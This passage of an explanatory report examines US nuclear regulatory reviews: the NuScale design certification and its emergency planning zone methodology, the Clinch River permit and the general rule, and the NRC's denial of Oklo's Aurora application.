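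The method was stress averaging. Engineers divide a computer model of a building into small elements and compare the force on each with its strength. Ma pointed to a wall element that would face a force of about 3.8 million pounds in the design earthquake but could withstand only 1.2 million. NuScale averaged the stress over ten elements to get a lower value. Ma argued that concrete is brittle, so engineers should calculate whether the neighbouring elements can take the extra load. He also wanted proof that the building would not collapse in a stronger "review-level" earthquake.

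The NRC staff answered him in May 2022 in *Responses to Submitter's Comments in February 14, 2022, Letter*. They considered averaging normal practice for reinforced concrete, which spreads its load as it cracks, and noted that the great majority of elements met the building code without it. For the element Ma cited, NuScale had also designed the steel reinforcement around the calculated forces and checked the wall as a whole.

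For the stronger earthquake, the staff compared each structure's strength with a ground acceleration of 0.84 g, which is 1.67 times the design level. They defined strength as the acceleration at which engineers are 95% confident that the chance of failure is no more than 5%. The lowest strengths were 0.88 g for the building's crane and 0.92 g for its outer walls.

The staff's reply addresses Ma's example in some detail, but the crane's margin is only about 5%. A future owner will also have to confirm that the building won't slide or overturn at its own site. The approval remained valid throughout, according to an NRC spokesman cited in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Nuclear Agency Seeks Documentation on Quake Safety of New Reactor Design* (2022). Passive cooling was irrelevant to the argument because it doesn't make a building stronger.

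### Why the review cost so much

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, was already complaining about the cost 14 months into the review. Its *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018) put NuScale's bill at $29 million so far and projected a total of $55 to $65 million, on top of $12 million for discussions before the application. NEI said the NRC had originally forecast $40 million. It thought a plant with a third of the safety systems of existing reactors should cost much less to review, and accused some NRC staff of asking for details they didn't need. NEI credited NuScale's Bergman as a significant contributor to the paper.

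Bergman's letter gave larger figures after the technical review ended. Preparing the application and getting it through the review had cost more than half a billion dollars. The staff had spent over a quarter of a million hours on it, and NuScale had made about two million pages available. The ACRS had held some 40 meetings. Bergman made five requests:

- a way to appeal against the staff's interpretations of the rules
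- more use of risk information
- a definition of a "credible" accident
- more reliance on later checks, such as inspections during construction
- a narrower role for the ACRS

He called the review a success overall, but argued that NuScale had often conceded points with no safety benefit because disputing them would have caused delay.

A year later, the NRC staff reported in *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) that NuScale had applied before finishing important tests and analyses. The required piping design was incomplete, and tests of the block valve were not ready. When NuScale ran those tests during the review, they led to numerous design changes. The staff tracked 29 "highly challenging issues", and NuScale made substantial changes throughout the review. NuScale had also asked for 60 days to answer formal questions, instead of the 30 the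 staff proposed, but met the 60-day deadline only about 70% of the time for the main application.

The staff admitted that they had set a 42-month schedule without giving NuScale an estimate of the hours, and had then exceeded their internal estimates without noticing early enough. They also acknowledged that reviewers worked in separate branches and did not always know how much their part mattered to the plant's overall risk, so some spent too much effort on minor matters. But the staff declined to create a new appeal process, since applicants could already go to senior managers or the Commission. They also declined to define "credible", because a single definition might not suit every design.

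These accounts are mostly compatible. The NRC could have spent less time on minor matters, and NuScale could have submitted a more finished design. NEI's comparison with the number of safety systems is the weakest part of the industry's case. When a plant has fewer systems, it relies more on each one, so reviewers need more evidence about each. The staff cited the chapter on electric power, where they could not properly judge whether the plant needed safety-related power until they had reviewed its cooling, instruments and accident analyses.

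If the NRC's fees came in near NEI's forecast total of $67 to $77 million, they made up no more than about 15% of the half-billion dollars. Most of the money went to NuScale's own work, including tests that a new kind of valve would have needed under any regulator. Bergman argued that some of the other work could have waited until a customer was ready to build.

### The second review

NuScale was already planning a more powerful module. In 2020 Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Utility Dive that the NRC was certifying a design NuScale didn't intend to sell. He thought raising the power could have major safety implications. NuScale replied that the existing design had large margins. The company settled on the US460, which has six 77 MW modules, and the NRC (2025) approved it on 29 May 2025.

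| | First design (US600) | Second design (US460) |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical power per module | 50 MW | 77 MW |
| Modules in the plant | Up to 12 | 6 |
| NRC accepted the application | March 2017 | July 2023 |
| Staff finished the safety evaluation | August 2020 | May 2025 |
| Time taken | 41 months | 22 months |

The main credit carried over to the US460, which relies on no electrical power for its safety functions in design basis accidents. NuScale again requested exemptions from criteria 17 and 18. The plant does have backup diesel generators, and its direct current supply, though not safety-related, holds the reactor vent valves closed. Losing that supply could open the valves unnecessarily, so the later edition of the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Evaluation* relies on reliability and availability controls for it. Westinghouse had accepted similar controls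 on the AP1000's backup systems.

The second review was faster partly because the NRC had already done much of the work. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards described both its own review and the staff's as a "delta review" of the differences between the two designs, including the second design's higher power.

The staff had also changed how they worked. *Response to the NuScale Design Certification Application Lessons Learned Report* (Shams and Smith, 2022) set out plans to study a draft of the PRA before the application arrived and to assign reviewers according to risk. A technical adviser would coordinate the parts of the review, and a public dashboard would track time and cost. The staff also checked a draft of the whole application. In the NRC's *NuScale Standard Design Approval Application Readiness Assessment Observations Report* (2022), they warned that NuScale's effort to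 shorten the document might have removed information they needed to judge the design's safety. NuScale could fix such gaps before the formal review began.

The NRC finished the review ahead of schedule and under budget. Its count of 22 months leaves out some earlier work, because the staff began auditing the PRA in March 2023, four months before the review's official start.

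## NuScale's emergency planning zone

NuScale also wanted regulatory credit in off-site emergency planning. It believed its plants needed advance plans for sheltering and evacuation only within a much shorter distance than the usual 10 miles, and it developed a way to calculate that distance. It submitted the method to the NRC in *Methodology for Establishing the Technical Basis for Plume Exposure Emergency Planning Zones* (2015), a year before it applied for design certification, and asked the agency to review the two in parallel. The NRC approved a heavily revised version in October 2022, more than two years after its staff had finished reviewing the reactor.

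A circle with a 10-mile radius covers 314 square miles, so a smaller emergency planning zone could greatly benefit a utility. NuScale built on a 2013 white paper in which NEI argued that small zones would make it easier to replace an old fossil-fuel plant with a reactor, or to put a reactor next to industrial customers. NEI also argued that small zones would simplify dealings between the plant and nearby communities.

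### Where the 10 miles came from

US nuclear plants have two emergency planning zones. The first, with a 10-mile radius, is for protecting people who could breathe in radioactive material or receive a dose from a passing cloud. The second, with a radius of about 50 miles, is for protecting people from contaminated food and water. NuScale's method covers only the first zone, because the size of the second depends on how people use the land around each site.

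Both distances come from NUREG-0396, a 1978 study by a task force of the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Safety Evaluation for NuScale Topical Report, TR-0915-17772* (2022) explains the reasoning. The task force wanted plans that would reduce doses in a range of accidents, including some worse than the plants were designed for. It therefore combined the design basis accidents of existing plants with severe accidents from WASH-1400, a 1975 risk study of US reactors. The severe accidents included melted cores, failed containments and large releases.

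The task force compared the results with two dose levels. The EPA advises sheltering or evacuation when people would otherwise receive 1 to 5 rem, and a dose of about 200 rem in a short time can cause early injury. The zone's outer edge had to be where doses from design basis accidents would not exceed the EPA's levels, and where the chance of a 200 rem dose in a severe accident was low and falling with distance. The choice of 10 miles was still partly a judgement. A later NRC paper described the safety margin as "qualitatively found adequate as a matter of judgment". The NRC also expected that officials could build on the plans for the inner 10 miles to extend their response if an accident turned out worse.

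The NRC adopted emergency planning zones in a 1979 policy statement and wrote them into its rules in 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident. Its rules let applicants seek a different zone size, case by case, for gas-cooled reactors and for reactors producing no more than 250 MW of heat. The NRC approved 5-mile zones for several plants under this provision or through similar decisions, and permanently closed plants have reduced their zones to the site boundary. NuScale's 160 MW module was below the 250 MW limit, but the provision didn't specify how to choose the zone size.

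### NuScale's method

NuScale kept the logic of the 1978 study and replaced its generic accidents with ones from the plant's own PRA. The approved version, NuScale Power's *Methodology for Establishing the Technical Basis for Plume Exposure Emergency Planning Zones* (2022), works like this:

1. **Collect the accidents.** The applicant lists every accident sequence in a PRA that covers all hazards and all operating states, including shutdown.
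2. **Remove the rarest.** Leaving earthquakes aside, the applicant keeps every sequence that would damage the core at least once in 10 million years per module. If the estimate is up to ten times lower than that, the applicant checks the top of its uncertainty range (the 95th percentile) and keeps the sequence if that value reaches the cut-off. This catches "cliff-edge" cases, in which a small error in a frequency could remove an important accident.
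3. **Look for accidents that affect several modules.** Examples include the loss of a shared system, or a fault that makes the same valve fail in each module. The applicant applies the same cut-off to these.
4. **Add other releases.** The applicant always includes a standard release from the design basis analysis. It must also consider hazards such as the spent fuel pool or a module dropped during refuelling.
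5. **Sort the accidents by containment.** An accident is "less severe" if the containment stays intact and "more severe" if it fails or something bypasses it. If the applicant can't tell, it analyses both versions.
6. **Calculate the releases and doses.** One computer code estimates the source term, and another, MACCS, models how wind and rain would spread it.
7. **Find the distance.** The zone must be large enough to satisfy all the dose limits below. Its edge is therefore the largest of the separate distances, and it can never lie inside the site boundary.

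| Accident | Limit at the edge of the zone | Time exposed to the plume and ground |
|---|---|---|
| Design basis release | 1 rem in average weather, 5 rem in unfavourable weather | 96 hours |
| Core damage, containment intact | 1 rem in average weather, 5 rem in unfavourable weather | 96 hours |
| Core damage, containment failed or bypassed | A low chance of a 200 rem acute dose | 24 hours |

Several of these choices are cautious. The dose calculation assumes nobody shelters or leaves during the exposure. The applicant must use several years of local weather records and take the year that gives the highest dose. The design basis release passes from the containment straight into the open air, with no credit for the building around it. The cut-off applies to core damage, whether or not any radioactive material escapes, so the analysis includes some accidents that would release very little.

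Other choices favour a smaller zone. The cut-off applies to each module separately, which NuScale justified by pointing out that the 1978 study also worked per reactor. For a plant with twelve modules, it corresponds to about one accident somewhere on the site every 830,000 years. The method excludes simultaneous random failures of several modules, which is reasonable because they would be extremely rare. It also excludes sabotage, as long as the plant meets the NRC's rules on security, aircraft impact, and large fires and explosions. A PRA can't estimate how often someone will attack a plant, so a frequency cut-off would not work for sabotage. But excluding it means that the size of the zone doesn't account for a successful attack.

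The applicant then tests how far uncertain inputs could change the result. For the most frequent accident of each severity, it runs the release and dose calculations many times with different inputs and re-examines any input that contributes more than 5% of the variation. It must also review the plant's layers of defence and the assumptions behind its PRA. These checks are unlikely to reveal an accident that the PRA omits.

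### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented, including the three classes of accident. The site boundary is 0.4 miles from the reactors. For the 1 rem limits, suppose that the average dose falls with distance r, in miles, like this:

dose at r = (dose at one mile) × r^(−1.5)

Setting the dose to 1 rem gives r = (dose at one mile)^(2/3). If the design basis release (class A) produces 0.05 rem at one mile, the dose is within the limit at 0.14 miles and beyond. If core damage with an intact containment (class B) produces 0.2 rem at one mile, the distance is 0.34 miles.

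Class C is core damage with a bypassed containment. NuScale withheld the details of the 200 rem test from the public version of the approved method, but the 2018 edition of NuScale Power's *Methodology* includes them. The edge of the zone must lie where the chance of exceeding 200 rem, given that the core has been damaged, falls rapidly below 1 in 1,000. This chance is a weighted average:

P(r) = Σ fᵢ pᵢ(r) / F

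Here fᵢ is the yearly frequency of severe accident i, pᵢ(r) is the chance, over the range of weather conditions, that its dose at distance r exceeds 200 rem, and F is the total frequency of core damage.

Suppose class B happens 6 times in 10 million years and class C twice, so F is 8 per 10 million years and class C makes up a quarter of it. If class C has a 0.02 chance of exceeding 200 rem at 0.2 miles, P is 0.005, which is too high. If the chance drops to 0.002 at 0.3 miles, P is 0.0005, which passes.

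| Invented class | Frequency in 10 million years | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| A: design basis release | Always included | 0.14 miles |
| B: core damage, containment intact | 6 | 0.34 miles |
| C: core damage, containment bypassed | 2 | 0.3 miles |

All three distances are inside the site boundary, so the zone ends at the boundary, 0.4 miles out, and nobody who lives off the site is in it.

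Suppose the analysts find a class of accident they had missed, class D, which damages several modules at once, causes their containments to fail and happens twice in 10 million years. F rises to 10 in 10 million years, and class D makes up a fifth of it. Class C adds almost nothing to P at these longer distances.

| Distance | Chance of exceeding 200 rem in class D | Chance given any core damage (P) |
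|---|---|---|
| 1 mile | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 2 miles | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| 3 miles | 0.003 | 0.0006 |

The edge of the zone moves from 0.4 miles to about 3 miles and the area grows about 56-fold, but the total frequency of core damage rises by only a quarter. That frequency, once in a million years, is still a hundredth of the NRC's goal of once in 10,000 years, and the plant still meets the goal for large releases. The size of the zone therefore depends much more on whether the PRA includes the worst accidents than on its overall estimate of risk.

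The zone's size also depends on the estimated frequency of those accidents. If the analysts had estimated class D at 8 times in a billion years, 1/25 of their actual figure, the method would have excluded it without calculating a dose, and the zone would have returned to the site boundary. An estimate for an event this rare could easily be wrong by a factor of 25.

The 2018 test can also require a larger zone for a safer plant, because it measures the danger relative to all core damage. If a designer eliminated class B, class D would make up half of the remaining core damage, and P at 3 miles would rise to 0.0015, which would require a larger zone. NuScale noticed that the test works less well with very few severe accidents. When only one or two remain, the 2018 edition recommends also comparing the dose from each directly with 200 rem.

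### The dispute over earthquakes

Earthquakes are likely to dominate the risk from a NuScale plant, and a very strong one could damage several modules at once. An important question was therefore how rare an earthquake had to be for the applicant to ignore it.

In the 2018 edition, NuScale checked whether the plant's structures could withstand an earthquake 1.67 times as strong as the design-basis earthquake. The NRC staff objected in March 2019 that the Commission had approved this kind of test for certifying a design, but not for setting the size of a zone. Every structure in the design would pass, so the calculation would exclude earthquakes. By NuScale's own estimates, earthquakes would have stayed in the calculation if the company had used the core damage cut-off that it applied to other accidents.

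NuScale Power (2019) gave several reasons for leaving out very strong earthquakes. Records go back only about 300 years, so estimates for the rarest earthquakes are very uncertain. A very strong earthquake would also wreck roads, bridges and communications, so a pre-planned evacuation would not work well. NuScale thought an improvised national response would do better, and that its sturdy plant would add little to the harm from the earthquake itself. It also noted that existing plants all had 10-mile zones regardless of their earthquake risk, and that plants with 5-mile zones had faced very different risks.

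The point about roads is good, but it supports making a different plan for earthquakes more than having none. NuScale itself said that people should still attempt to shelter or evacuate. The comparison with existing plants is less convincing. Operators of those plants didn't need to calculate earthquake risk because they accepted a large fixed zone, whereas NuScale wanted a smaller one based on a calculation.

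NuScale's 2020 edition proposed to ignore earthquakes expected less than once in 100,000 years. The staff rejected this value too. An earthquake slightly rarer than that, with a one in ten chance of damaging the core, would cause core damage almost once in a million years. This is nearly ten times the cut-off frequency for other accidents, but the applicant would still ignore it. The staff and NuScale also disagreed about whether the 1978 study considered earthquakes in choosing 10 miles. NuScale had found no sign that it did, while the staff pointed to the treatment of earthquakes in WASH-1400. The staff wanted the new method to include severe accidents with large releases, as the old one had.

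NuScale then proposed a third value, which it keeps confidential. The staff developed a "risk gap" approach to judge whether this value was adequate, and they accepted the value with conditions. The ACRS endorsed the result, but its public letter doesn't explain the calculation. Outsiders therefore can't check the value used to decide which earthquakes count, even though it may largely determine the size of the zone.

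The NRC attached eight conditions to the whole method. The conditions on earthquakes limit the confidential value to sites where the expected shaking stays within the range NuScale designed for. They also tie it to the strength of the plant as a whole, measured as in the staff's reply to John Ma. An applicant must demonstrate both when it applies for a licence, and again for the finished plant before loading fuel. The second demonstration is useful because the relief depends on how well the builders carry out the design, which nobody can check on paper.

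### A method without a zone

The NRC has approved a method for calculating the zone's size, but not any particular size. Each applicant has to use its own PRA, weather records and earthquake data. NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval* dates the final approved version to 26 October 2022. World Nuclear News' *US regulator approves methodology for SMR emergency planning* (2022) reported that the method could limit the zone to the site boundary at a plant planned by UAMPS, a group of western US utilities. UAMPS and NuScale cancelled that project in November 2023. No US plant appears to have used the method since, and NuScale Power's *Understanding Emergency Planning Zones* states only that its US plants are "expected" to need a site-boundary zone.

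The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the approval but plans to review the first application that uses the method. It wants the staff to examine the PRA rigorously, including the effect of the items that were unfinished when the NRC certified the design. The staff had asked in 2019 how a PRA for an unbuilt plant could be good enough to support a smaller zone. NuScale acknowledged that a new design has no operating history and that nobody can walk through the plant to check the model against it, but left the future applicant to show that its PRA is adequate.

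The committee also warned about zones that extend less than a mile. At that range, the dose may depend less on distance than on the timing and chemistry of the release and on how air swirls around buildings. This makes older versions of MACCS unreliable within about 500 metres, so the approved method requires a newer model that the NRC has accepted, or a comparison with another accepted code. Short distances are a practical concern because a simple numerical example in the method gives only 0.03 miles (about 50 metres), although a real zone would still extend to the site boundary.

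In 2020, NuScale tried to extend the method to all advanced reactors. The staff replied that much of it made sense only for water-cooled designs (NuScale Power, 2021). Core damage is not a useful measure for many reactors with different fuels and coolants, and an applicant can't sort accidents by the state of the containment if the reactor has no conventional containment. NuScale withdrew the extension. The approved version covers only NuScale designs with certain features, such as modules in a below-ground pool and safety functions that work for 72 hours without power or operators.

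The ACRS expected small zones to be harder to justify for reactors that don't use water as a coolant. These reactors may release less radioactive material, which would support a small zone, but engineers have little operating experience with them and no sound estimates of how often severe accidents would happen. The committee thought engineering judgement might have to replace some of the calculations.

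### Clinch River and the general rule

While the NRC was still reviewing NuScale's method, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, obtained a similar concession for a site on the Clinch River in Tennessee. TVA was seeking an early site permit, which settles questions about a site before the company has chosen a reactor. It proposed its own method for setting the zone and asked for an exemption from the 10-mile rule. The exemption would apply only if the eventual reactor's source term stayed within stated limits. NEI's *NRC Staff Agrees Small Modular Reactors Won't Need Large-Scale Emergency Zones* reports that in July 2018 the NRC staff found, through an audit, that a plant based on NuScale's design would meet the conditions for a zone ending at the site boundary.

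The NRC granted the permit in December 2019. The staff found that TVA's approach gave the same level of protection as the zones around large plants. The Commission denied that a site-boundary zone would eliminate a layer of defence in depth, saying emergency planning would be "appropriately scaled to reflect the potential hazards posed by the facility".

The NRC was also writing a general rule, so that applicants wouldn't each need an exemption. Its staff had first described the idea to the Commission in 2011, and the Commission approved the start of the rulemaking in 2015. The proposed rule, published in May 2020, gave small modular reactors and other new technologies an alternative to the 10-mile zone. An applicant could draw the zone around the area where a person might receive more than 1 rem in the 96 hours after a release, considering a range of accidents. The final rule, 10 CFR 50.160,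 took effect in December 2023 and uses the same dose and period.

A dose limit doesn't determine which accidents belong in the range, so an applicant still has to justify its choice. The questions NuScale and the staff argued over, such as how rare an earthquake must be before it can be ignored, can therefore come up again with each new design.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and some outside critics objected to the rule. FEMA reviews the off-site emergency plans for nuclear plants, and under the older rules the NRC relies on FEMA's findings when deciding whether to grant a licence. If the zone ends at the site boundary, FEMA has no dedicated off-site plan to review, and nearby towns would depend on their general disaster plans. NEI's 2013 white paper had recommended more than this, including off-site emergency plans, a certified plan for all hazards and a way to extend the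 response beyond the zone.

For the rule, as at Clinch River, the NRC reasoned that planning should match the hazard and that people near a small reactor would have the same protection as people near a large one. That reasoning is fair if the calculated doses are right. But a dedicated emergency plan is most valuable when they are wrong, and a site-boundary zone removes that plan based on the same calculation. The ACRS came close to this concern in its letter on NuScale, which described prudent emergency planning as ultimately a matter of defence in depth. Still, a 10-mile zone for every reactor, regardless of size, would require local officials to prepare for doses that some designs could hardly produce.

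In July 2026, as part of its licensing overhaul, the NRC proposed to make this kind of emergency planning available to every type of reactor, and allowed 45 days for comments after publication. The owner of a large plant could then also seek a smaller zone. A 3,400 MW reactor contains roughly 20 times as much short-lived radioactive material as a 160 MW module, so its owner would usually find the 1 rem limit much harder to meet close to the plant. But the plant would qualify on the same terms if the owner could show that pumps, filters and a strong containment kept the dose low enough. Under such a rule, a small core or passive cooling would help an applicant only as far as it lowered the calculated dose.

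## Oklo Aurora: an application denied for missing analysis

In March 2020 Oklo, a Californian start-up, applied for a licence to build a reactor with a fortieth of the heat output of one NuScale module. It wanted more regulatory credit than NuScale, proposing to have no licensed operators, off-site emergency plan or safety-related equipment. The NRC denied the application in January 2022 because Oklo hadn't supplied enough analysis to determine whether the reactor was safe.

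### A four-megawatt reactor

Oklo planned to build the Aurora reactor at Idaho National Laboratory and generate 1.5 MW of electricity. According to Oklo's *Final Safety Analysis Report* (2020), the core would produce 4 MW of heat, about a quarter of what one fuel assembly produces at Diablo Canyon, a large Californian plant. In the design, each of the core's 114 cells holds a hollow cylinder of metal fuel with a heat pipe through the middle. A heat pipe is a sealed tube in which a liquid metal boils at the hot end and condenses at the cool end, which moves heat without a pump. No coolant flows through the core, and nothing in it is under much pressure. When the fuel gets too hot, it expands, more neutrons leak out, and the chain reaction slows. Any one of three shutdown rods can stop the reaction.

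Oklo put the decay heat one day after shutdown at 21 kilowatts (kW). The formula in the first section gives 19 kW for a reactor that has run for a year, so the figure is plausible. The core and the structures around it weigh about 90 tons. If none of the first day's decay heat escaped, it would warm that much steel by only about 60°C. In slides for the NRC, Oklo compared the heat after 12 hours to a lawnmower's and said it could meet the regulatory limits through "inherent, physical characteristics as opposed to active or even passive systems".

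Oklo argued that these characteristics simplified the environmental and security analyses as well as the safety analysis. The NRC's *Oklo Power Combined Operating License Application for the Aurora at INL* (2020) lists a safety report of 476 pages and an environmental report of 46. The relief Oklo wanted was extensive, as Oklo (2020) explained in its answers to the NRC's questions about accidents:

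| Usual requirement | Oklo's proposal | Its main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Off-site emergency planning | A zone ending at the walls of the building | No accident would give a member of the public 1 rem |
| Licensed operators | "Onsite monitors" who can only shut the reactor down | Fully automatic control |
| Cybersecurity programme | An exemption | A shutdown system with no digital computers or network |
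| An assumed release of fission products | An exemption | No credible accident releases any |

### The worst accident anyone can believe in

Oklo built its safety case on a maximum credible accident, the worst accident judged physically believable. The idea dates from early US regulation. In the late 1940s, a government committee judged reactors by a worst case so severe that most water-cooled plants would have had to be hundreds of miles from any town. By about 1960, regulators were using the worst accident that a single equipment failure or operating error could cause. For water-cooled plants, they chose a broken main pipe, followed by melted fuel and a partial release of radioactive material into the containment.

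An applicant that uses a maximum credible accident has to show that it looked for every serious accident and had good reasons to discard any that were worse than the one it chose. An applicant that uses a maximum hypothetical accident, as Kairos did for Hermes, doesn't have to rule out much else, because it assumes something worse than it believes possible.

Oklo started with accidents that other companies and regulators had considered for earlier reactors, especially large water-cooled plants and PRISM, a sodium-cooled design from the 1980s. It removed those that couldn't happen in the Aurora, grouped the rest and simulated the worst in each group. Oklo counted an accident as credible only if it was physically possible and started from a single event. It then added one more failure as a margin. In the accident it selected, the reactor loses all its normal cooling and one of the three shutdown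 rods fails to drop. The fuel stays more than 500°C below its melting point of 1,200°C, and no radioactive material gets out.

The NRC staff explained their doubts in a November 2020 letter, *Oklo Power LLC Extension of Step 1 Technical Review*. Three of the requests for relief, on emergency planning, the assumed release and parts of the environmental review, depended on the choice of accident.

The staff first wanted a systematic search for things that could go wrong, particularly with the Aurora's own equipment. Accident lists from older reactors are a poor guide to a core with heat pipes. The staff quoted the ACRS, which had just recommended that designers of novel reactors search "with no preconceptions that could limit the creative process". The staff also suggested several established methods, such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers examine how each part could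 fail.

The NRC also asked how Oklo decided that a failure was "not mechanistically possible", and what reliability it assumed in doing so. For example, Oklo left out an important group of accidents, those in which the reactor loses its cooling and also fails to shut down, because it considered the shutdown system reliable. But that system infers fuel temperature from sensors at the cool end of the heat pipes instead of measuring it directly. When the NRC asked for evidence that this works, Oklo cited KRUSTY, an earlier experiment with a heat-pipe reactor, and promised to run three tests on an electrically heated cell after the licence was issued but before start-up.

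The last doubt concerned Oklo's assumption that the metal fuel would hold all the fission products. The staff cited data from Experimental Breeder Reactor-II (EBR-II), a government fast reactor in Idaho, which suggested that some would leave the fuel once about 1% of its atoms had split. The Aurora's fuel would approach that level by the end of its life. In its safety report, Oklo acknowledged that a small amount would escape the fuel, and relied on the steel can around each fuel element to hold it. Yet Oklo took no credit for the cans in its accident analysis, and told the NRC that it had neglected the small amount. If the cans leaked, there could have been a small release. The dose might well have been trivial, but Oklo needed to calculate it.

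### Nothing classed as safety-related

The NRC also wanted Oklo to classify the plant's equipment and explain its reasoning. The NRC's *DRAFT Request for Additional Information* quotes the agency's regulatory definition of safety-related equipment, which includes anything the plant relies on to shut the reactor down and keep it shut down. Under that definition, the Aurora's shutdown rods would be safety-related.

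Oklo (2020), answering questions about classification, said the definition of "safety-related" was written for water-cooled reactors. It instead classed a feature as safety-related only if, without it, people off site could receive more than the NRC's dose limit for siting. Nothing in the Aurora met this test. Oklo said it had confirmed this by assuming several extreme releases from the fuel, none of which led to doses close to the limit. Its written answer did not give the size of those releases or the doses.

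Even in a reactor with so few parts, classification connects the credit for an inherent feature to the hardware that provides it. The feature protects people only if the builder uses the right material in the right shape and nobody later changes it. According to Oklo's answers, the fuel's thermal conductivity was the most critical assumption in calculating its temperature, so the company applied its strictest quality controls to that property while maintaining that it wasn't safety-related. Without an agreed classification, the NRC couldn't tell which other properties needed the same controls.

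Oklo did not commit to established engineering codes for designing and building the equipment. Instead, it promised certain results and planned to test the finished plant to show that it achieved them. If a test failed, the reactor could not start. Oklo wrote that this approach reduced the burden of a large test programme before licensing.

Start-up tests are a sensible way to check construction, but the NRC has to reach its safety findings before it issues a licence. For reactors that use simplified, inherent or passive means of safety, 10 CFR 50.43(e)(1) requires the applicant to demonstrate the performance of each safety feature through analysis, tests, experience or a combination of these. The staff also said Oklo had not addressed how materials will behave after years of heat and radiation, and start-up tests reveal little about that.

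### Twenty-two months of questions

The NRC staff noticed the gaps before they accepted the application. Normally they would have listed the missing information and held the application back until Oklo provided it. World Nuclear News' *NRC to begin first-of-a-kind licence review* reported that the agency saw little precedent for such a novel design and cited a 2019 law that encourages innovation. In June 2020 the agency instead accepted the application under a new two-step process. In the first step, the staff and Oklo would settle four basic topics, which the staff expected to take five months and 2,500 hours. The staff would set a schedule for the full review only after that step.

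The NRC's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022) gives the agency's account of what followed. The staff held public meetings in August 2020, sent formal questions in September and received answers on 30 October. They closed the topic of which rules applied to the Aurora and merged quality assurance into the classification topic. In November they told Oklo that its answers on the accident and on classification were insufficient. In early December, Oklo asked them to pause the review.

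Seven months later, Oklo submitted two topical reports describing general methods for use with any reactor. The staff found both too incomplete to review, explained why in writing and held three more meetings. Oklo revised the reports in October 2021, but the staff found "no new substantive information" in the revisions. The NRC's *Topical Report Completeness Determination* noted that the topical report on accidents still let a user adopt all, some or none of the established ways of searching for hazards.

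The NRC denied the application on 6 January 2022. It wrote that the denial was "not a determination on the safety, security, or merits of the application", and Oklo was free to apply again. Oklo could also have demanded a hearing within 30 days of the official notice, according to the Federal Register (2022).

### Was the regulator or the applicant at fault?

According to its slides, Oklo told the NRC in August 2020 that guidance written for large water-cooled reactors would make very small plants a "non-starter". In another set of slides, *Classification of Components*, it stated that no rule required it to submit a classification. After the denial, Wesoff warned in *Nuclear startup Oklo gets thumbs-down from regulators* that the US industry was in trouble if innovative designs couldn't get through the NRC. Beyond Nuclear, which opposed the project, blamed the company, arguing in *NRC rejects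 Oklo application to build and operate a micro-reactor* (2022) that Oklo was better at painting a picture of its reactor than at supporting a coherent safety review.

The correspondence partly supports Oklo's side. The NRC had no settled standard for an application like this one, and by accepting it incomplete, the agency may have encouraged Oklo to think the application was nearly good enough. Some of the staff's objections to the topical reports concerned what other companies might do with the methods, which had little bearing on the Aurora. But Oklo had chosen to write general reports instead of reports specific to its own reactor.

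The charge that the NRC couldn't handle a simple design is harder to sustain. The staff had departed from their own procedure to accept the application. They named methods that Oklo could use and invited it to propose others. Before applying, Oklo had tried an industry method for choosing accidents and classifying equipment, then replaced it with its own. On classification, the NRC cited a rule requiring applicants to identify equipment important to safety. Oklo could have sought an exemption, but its licensing report neither requested nor justified one, according to the NRC's other *Topical Report Completeness Determination*.

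Oklo had simulated heat flow through the whole reactor, examined 36 external hazards and shown the staff a spreadsheet of the events it considered, so critics overstated their case if they meant that it had done no work. But the staff couldn't find the reasoning that led from this work to a single accident with no release.

A simple design shortens some of the safety argument. The Aurora needed no analysis of emergency core cooling because it had no such system and no coolant to lose. But the claim that "no credible accident causes a release" covers everything that could go wrong, so supporting it takes a thorough search, however few parts the reactor has. The claim also relied almost entirely on the fuel, at the expense of defence in depth.

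Oklo could have made a shorter argument by assuming that a large share of the radioactive material escapes, calculating the dose and comparing it with the limits. That argument depends on how much material the reactor contains, so a gap in the list of accidents matters much less. Oklo estimated that even after 20 years, the Aurora would hold less than 0.5% of the fission products in a large water-cooled reactor. That amount isn't obviously harmless to someone nearby, so the calculation would still have been necessary. Oklo partly made this argument in its answers of October 2020, which cited the small inventory to support its exemptions on emergency planning, operators and cybersecurity, though only as a secondary reason for the last two. It also said it had done the calculations, and if it had submitted them in full, the staff could at least have checked its strongest point.

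### A larger Aurora and a different authority

Oklo didn't resubmit the 1.5 MW design. The NRC's *Oklo Aurora Powerhouse* describes the successor as a liquid-metal-cooled reactor producing up to 75 MW of electricity, fifty times as much as the original. If it converts heat to electricity about as efficiently as the original, it would produce some 200 MW of heat, and about 0.9 MW of decay heat one day after shutdown, so the lawnmower comparison no longer applies. The new design also uses flowing sodium, while the first had only a few litres sealed into each cell.

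Oklo's *Passive Safety Infographic* (2026) calls the new Aurora "inherently safe by nature", the kind of label the IAEA advised against in 1991. Its better argument is the precedent of EBR-II, which ran for 30 years and demonstrated that it could shut down and cool itself without outside help. The original Aurora had no such close precedent, because no commercial reactor had used heat pipes.

Oklo has also approached the NRC more gradually. In a 2023 letter introducing its *Safety Classification Overview*, the company described classification as an open item from the denied application and said it wanted to resolve it before applying again. According to the cover letter to Oklo's *Principal Design Criteria for the Aurora Powerhouse* (2026), the NRC issued its final evaluation of the new reactor's principal design criteria, the basic requirements the design must meet, on 22 April 2026. Later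 applications can build on this approval, although it isn't a licence.

Meanwhile, Oklo has made faster progress with the Department of Energy (DOE), which can authorise reactors under its own pilot programme. In June 2026 the DOE approved a preliminary safety analysis for the Aurora in Idaho (World Nuclear News, *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor*, 2026). Nuclear Engineering International's *Oklo clears DOE safety milestone* calls this the third of four major steps towards permission to build and operate the plant. In the approved analysis, Oklo commits to identifying risks systematically and modelling how systems could fail, which is much of what the NRC staff had wanted in 2020.

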